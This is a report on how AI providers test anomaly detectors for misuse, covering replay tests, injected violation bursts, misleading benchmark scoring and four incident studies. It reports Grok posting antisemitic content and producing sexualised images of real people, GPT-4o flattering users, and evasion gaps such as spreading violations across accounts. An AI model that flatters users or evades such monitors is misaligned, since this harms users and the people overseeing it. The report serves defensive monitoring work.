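A replay runs the detector over stored traffic in its original order and records when it would have raised an alarm. At each point, the detector may use only data that existed at the time. A baseline that includes later days, or a classifier trained on the event itself, makes the detector look better than it would have performed at the time.

A problem that is harder to fix is that the provider only knows about events that somebody found. Suppose there were 20 events last year. The old detector caught 8, user reports revealed 2 more, and nobody learned of the other 10. A new detector would have caught 6 of the known events and 8 of the unknown ones, but the provider could count only the 6, so the new detector would look worse than the old one.

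| | Old detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| Known events caught | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| All events caught | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

The replay makes the old detector look better, and it counts the new detector's eight discoveries as false alarms. If the provider then adjusts the new detector until it catches all ten known events, the detector may get worse at finding the others.

The provider's past responses also distort replay results. If the provider suspended a customer on the third day of an event, a detector that needs five days of data will miss that event in the replay, even though it would have caught the event if the misuse had continued.

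To reduce the bias, reviewers can read the alarms without knowing which detector raised them. The provider should also choose the detector's settings using events before a certain date and test it on later ones. The overlap between the two detectors gives a rough estimate of the total number of events. If the new detector's 14 events include 5 of the old detector's 8, the estimate is 8 × 14 ÷ 5, or about 22. This assumes that the detectors make independent errors. If they tend to catch the same events, the estimate is too low.

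### Adding artificial bursts

The provider can test detectors without relying on past discoveries by adding bursts of labelled violations to a copy of ordinary traffic. It then knows when each burst began, so it can measure the detection delay as well as the share of bursts caught. It can also vary the size, duration and concentration of the bursts. To compare detectors fairly, it has to set their thresholds to produce the same number of false alarms a week.

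A complete test for the 2,000 slices in the running example could look like this:

1. **Traffic.** Take 12 weeks of stored traffic with no confirmed events. Use the first six weeks to fit baselines and set thresholds, and the last six for the test.
2. **False alarms.** Set each detector's threshold to allow at most seven false alarms a week across all slices. Run it on the last six weeks without any added violations to check this. If it raises 42 alarms, the true rate is probably between 5 and 9.5 a week.
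3. **Violations.** Collect violations from confirmed cases and red-teaming, and sort them by method, such as one jailbreak or one style of phishing. Leave out any that the classifier's developers trained it on. Build each burst from a single method.
4. **Bursts.** Spread 30, 60, 120 or 240 violations over 6, 12, 24 or 48 hours, in either one account or ten. Start at a random hour. This gives 32 combinations. With 200 bursts for each, a detection rate of 80% has a margin of about 5.5 percentage points.
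5. **Processing.** Give each added conversation the country, topic and model version of a real one from the same account, and run the live classifier on it. Adding flags directly would skip the classifier and test only the statistics.
6. **Results.** Count a burst as caught if an affected slice raises an alarm before the first full day after the burst ends. Plot the share caught against the number of violations, with one curve for each duration. Plot the delay separately, and show next to it how many bursts the detector missed.

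The table shows the expected results for two detectors when one account has 120 violations. It assumes that each slice normally averages 4 flags an hour, that counts follow a Poisson distribution, that the classifier flags 80% of the violations, and that bursts start at midnight. One detector raises an alarm at 15 flags in an hour and the other at 131 in a day. Each raises six or seven false alarms a week.

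| Duration | Hourly test: caught | Average delay | Daily test: caught | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 100% | 1.1 hours | 100% | 24 hours |
| 12 hours | 96% | 3.8 hours | 100% | 24 hours |
| 24 hours | 34% | 12 hours | 100% | 24 hours |
| 48 hours | 7% | 24 hours | 98% | 27 hours |
| 96 hours | 2% | 48 hours | 52% | 55 hours |

The hourly test is much faster on short bursts and almost useless on long ones. A detection rate averaged over all the bursts would hide this difference and would depend mostly on which durations the tester included.

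How concentrated the violations are matters just as much. If the 120 violations are spread over ten accounts for six hours, the hourly test catches only about 4% of bursts and the daily test about 9%. A provider that injects bursts only into single accounts would not find this weakness, which scans across groups of accounts are meant to address.

Using one method per burst also changes the share of bursts caught. Suppose the classifier flags 95% of violations from each of four methods and 20% from a fifth, which still averages 80% across the five. If each 12-hour burst mixes all five methods, the hourly test catches 96% of bursts. With one method per burst, it catches 80%, because it misses nearly every burst that uses the fifth method. Real events usually come from one method, so 80% is the better forecast of how many the test will catch.

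Artificial bursts test a detector only on the harms somebody thought to add. They can measure how well it finds unlisted harms only if the provider first removes a known harm from the classifier's training and instructions, as Anthropic did with fraud and cyberattacks when it tested self-assessment.

### Why public benchmarks can mislead

Published comparisons are often a poor guide for a provider choosing a detector. Researchers test detectors on several public collections of time series with marked anomalies, mostly from servers, spacecraft and industrial equipment, but many of the scores are close to meaningless. The worst problem is a scoring rule called point adjustment, which Haowen Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018.

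Under point adjustment, if a detector marks any moment within an anomaly, the scorer treats the whole anomaly as correctly marked. This is reasonable because one alarm is often enough for people to respond, but it counts a single hit in a long anomaly as hundreds of correct points, while each false alarm counts as only one wrong point. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), point adjustment raises the F1 score of the same predictions from 0.32 to 0.85.

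Even random guessing can score well after the adjustment. Suppose events last 300 minutes each and take up 10% of the time, and a detector marks 1% of all minutes at random. The chance that it marks at least one minute of an event is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%, so its adjusted recall (the share of event minutes that count as caught) is 95%. *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (2023) derives the precision from Bayes' theorem, as Axelsson did for intrusion alarms. After the adjustment, 9.5% of all minutes count as correctly marked and 0.9% as wrongly marked, so the precision is 0.095 ÷ (0.095 + 0.009), or 91%. The detector's F1 score is 0.93, compared with 0.02 without the adjustment.

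*Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) reports that Kim and colleagues found uniformly random scores ranked first on adjusted F1 on most benchmark datasets, ahead of the leading methods of the time, but last on unadjusted F1.

*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) reviews several replacements. One makes the adjustment only if the detector marks the anomaly within its first few time steps, and another only if it marks at least a certain percentage of the anomaly. The review itself recommends a composite score for cases where one warning during the anomaly is enough. It counts recall by event and precision by individual points. The same random detector does much worse under all of them:

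| Scoring rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each minute separately | 10% | 1% | 0.02 |
| Point adjustment | 91% | 95% | 0.93 |
| Adjustment only after a hit in the first 10 minutes | 52% | 10% | 0.16 |
| Adjustment only if 20% of the event is marked | 10% | 1% | 0.02 |
| Composite score | 10% | 95% | 0.18 |

Even a good scoring rule can give random detectors high scores if the tester keeps the best of several attempts. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested the replacement scoring rules on six benchmarks by measuring how often a random detector reached 90% of the best real detector's score. A single random attempt did so on at most 11% of the series under any of the rules. Under affiliation-F1, which gives credit for marks close in time to an anomaly, the best of three attempts reached that threshold on a quarter of the series, and the best of 41 reached it on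 98%.

Scores based on ROC curves, which plot the share of anomalies caught against the false positive rate, passed the one-quarter mark after about 9 to 11 attempts. Scores based on precision and recall barely rose, except on one benchmark with many attempts. One likely reason is that when anomalies are rare, the false positive rate can be low even if most alarms are false. A provider that tries 40 settings on the same traffic and reports the best result makes the same mistake as a researcher who keeps the luckiest of 40 random detectors. The provider should choose settings using traffic from one period and report the result on traffic from another.

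The test data also have faults. Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh, who created one of the six benchmarks Lyu used, complained in 2021 that many older datasets contained wrong labels, unrealistically many anomalies, or anomalies so obvious that one line of code could find them. Several also had most of their anomalies near the end, so a detector could score well by flagging the end of each series. A provider is better off testing on its own traffic, scoring each event once, and reporting false alarms per week.

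### Running a new detector silently

After these tests, the provider can run the new detector on live traffic alongside the old one, without acting on the new detector's alarms. This reveals practical problems that don't show up in a replay, such as logs that arrive two hours late or a product launch that nobody entered in the calendar. It also gives a realistic count of false alarms. For example, 28 false alarms in four weeks imply a true rate of about 5 to 10 a week.

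Silent running is much worse at measuring how many events a detector catches. Suppose one event occurs each week, the old detector catches 60% of events, the new one catches 80%, and their errors are independent. The provider would need about 80 weeks of silent running for an 80% chance of showing that the new detector is better. It should therefore use artificial bursts to compare detection rates and silent running to check false alarms.

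Reviewers should read both detectors' alarms mixed together, without knowing which detector raised each one. The alarms that only one detector raised are the most useful, because they account for the difference between the two. Somebody has to read the new detector's most severe alarms at once, because it would be irresponsible not to act on a serious event. The provider can preserve the comparison by recording the time of the alarm before acting on it.

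Anthropic's self-assessment isn't silent in this sense, because its flags lead to investigations, according to Business Today.

### Four incidents

Real incidents test the whole monitoring system, including whether anyone responds. Two of these four incidents involve Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok also answers posts on the social network X.

| | Grok's antisemitic posts | GPT-4o update | Grok's sexualised images | Anthropic customer |
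|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2025 | April 2025 | December 2025 to January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Cause | A change to the code and instructions around the model | Training that gave users' ratings too much weight | Image editing with weak restrictions | One customer; the rest is unknown |
| Size | Unknown | Unknown, with about 500 million weekly users | Estimates from one a minute to 3 million in 11 days | More than 100,000 items |
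| Noticed first by | Unclear; xAI and users the same day | Some testers before release, then users | Users and outside researchers | Unknown |
| Time to detection | Within about half a day | About two to three days | Unknown | Unknown |
| Time to remedy | 16 hours | About five days | Two to three weeks | Unknown |

**Grok's antisemitic posts.** On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in replies on X. xAI later blamed an update from about 11 pm Pacific time the night before, which had brought back old instructions. These included an instruction to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, so Grok repeated some users' extremist views. xAI says it noticed the replies in the morning, and it switched the bot off on X at about 3 pm.

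An hourly count of hate-speech flags, split by software version, could probably have caught this overnight, because the change affected the whole service at once and the language was blatant. A daily count would have been too slow, because xAI switched the bot off hours before the end of the first full day after the update. Fixed test prompts would have worked only if some of them included hostile posts for Grok to answer, since it might have answered ordinary questions normally.

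**The GPT-4o update.** On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o that proved sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the offline tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

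Flattery doesn't generally break a usage policy, so a count of violations could have stayed flat. The ratings didn't reveal the problem either, because they had moved in the direction OpenAI wanted. A better test would have been to give the old and new versions the same prompts and score their answers for sycophancy, much as Richter and colleagues did for toxicity. OpenAI acknowledged that its release checks included no such test. After release, models that read conversations and group the faults they find, as in Sheahan's study, might have found the problem without a sycophancy score.

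**Grok's sexualised images.** From late December 2025, many X users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. Estimates of the scale differ enormously. CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025* cites a December analysis by Copyleaks, which makes tools for detecting AI content. Copyleaks estimated about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later extrapolated from a sample to about 3 million images in 11 days, or roughly 190 a minute. The Center counted all sexualised images, including those that may have been consensual, which explains at least part of the gap.

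Almost any method would have detected these Grok image-editing requests. They were short, similar and spread across many accounts, so they would have formed a fast-growing cluster, and a separate count of image edits would have risen within hours even at the lower estimate. But the images were also public. Techdirt recounts that Musk asked Grok for a bikini picture as a joke and replied "perfect" to the result. He later warned that people who used Grok to make illegal material would face consequences.

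X restricted image generation to paying users on 9 January and announced a block on such edits of real people on 14 January, though reporters could still obtain some afterwards. Difficulty detecting the edits evidently did not delay the response. According to Techdirt, some of the resulting arrests relied on X's own reports to NCMEC, so the company could identify individual cases. An anomaly detector is of little use if the people who receive its alarms don't consider the behaviour a violation or don't want to stop it.

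In August 2026, Anthropic traced more than 100,000 items of child abuse material to one customer. It isn't public when the activity began, how long it lasted, or whether the customer or its users were responsible. This is probably the August case that press reports credit to self-assessment. If so, it is the best evidence so far that self-assessment finds things other safeguards miss.

For one customer, 100,000 items is a very large number compared with Anthropic's usual totals. Anthropic sent NCMEC 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, about 83 a day. Even spread over a year, this customer's items would come to about 270 a day, though the comparison is rough because a report can cover several items. If existing classifiers had flagged most of the items, a simple daily count for each account would have raised an alarm almost immediately. Either the flags were missing, nobody was counting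 them by customer, or the episode was short.

There may have been no flags. Anthropic's *CSAM Detection and Reporting* (2026) describes hash matching on the company's own services, so the matching may not have covered a customer who reached Claude through another company's cloud. Hash matching also can't recognise new images or written material. If there were no flags, the remaining options were to follow the account's activity over time or to have a model read its conversations.

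In any case, a baseline set in early 2025 would have triggered alarms constantly by 2026. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content to NCMEC in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, because the company added classifiers to its hash matching in between.

Large counts like these need checking before anyone treats them as a measure of harm. In 2025, Amazon filed 1,098,047 reports of suspected abuse images in public web data it had collected to train models. Human reviewers later judged 99.6% of them false positives, leaving 4,376 confirmed cases. According to Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, Amazon filed at least 78% of the reports that NCMEC received in the first half of 2025 with the "Generative AI" box ticked, and none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated images. News coverage had presented the total as a flood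 of AI-generated abuse. Breaking the total down by reporting company would have revealed the mistake.

### Incidents nobody hears about

Published incidents are a biased sample, and the direction of the bias depends on who publishes them. News stories favour events that the provider's monitoring failed to stop. Suppose a provider has 100 safety events, quietly ends 95 of them within an hour, and learns about the other five from users. Only those five reach the press, so a reader of the news would conclude that monitoring never works.

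An incident from April 2026 fits this pattern. The Next Web reports that a few contractors used a stolen API key to reach Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks until an outsider tipped off Anthropic. Anthropic contained the activity within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day, so nearly all the delay came before detection. But cases that Anthropic's own monitors caught on the first day would be much less likely to make the news.

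Company reports have the opposite bias, because they mostly describe misuse that the company found and stopped. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that its cases are the most notable and novel ones and "aren't typical misuse". It covers December 2025 to August 2026, and child abuse material isn't among its seven categories of harm, so it doesn't show how common that material is.

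Ordinary misuse seems to be far more widespread than case studies suggest. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), Anthropic told investors it estimated that between 5% and 7% of its revenue from January to September 2026 came from customers who had broken its rules. The figure covers revenue from those customers, not from the violations themselves, and includes only customers whose violations Anthropic knows about or can estimate. No source records events that neither the company nor the public noticed, and slow misuse in private conversations is especially likely to go unnoticed. A provider that tunes its detectors to the four incidents above would therefore prepare mainly for sudden, large and mostly public failures.
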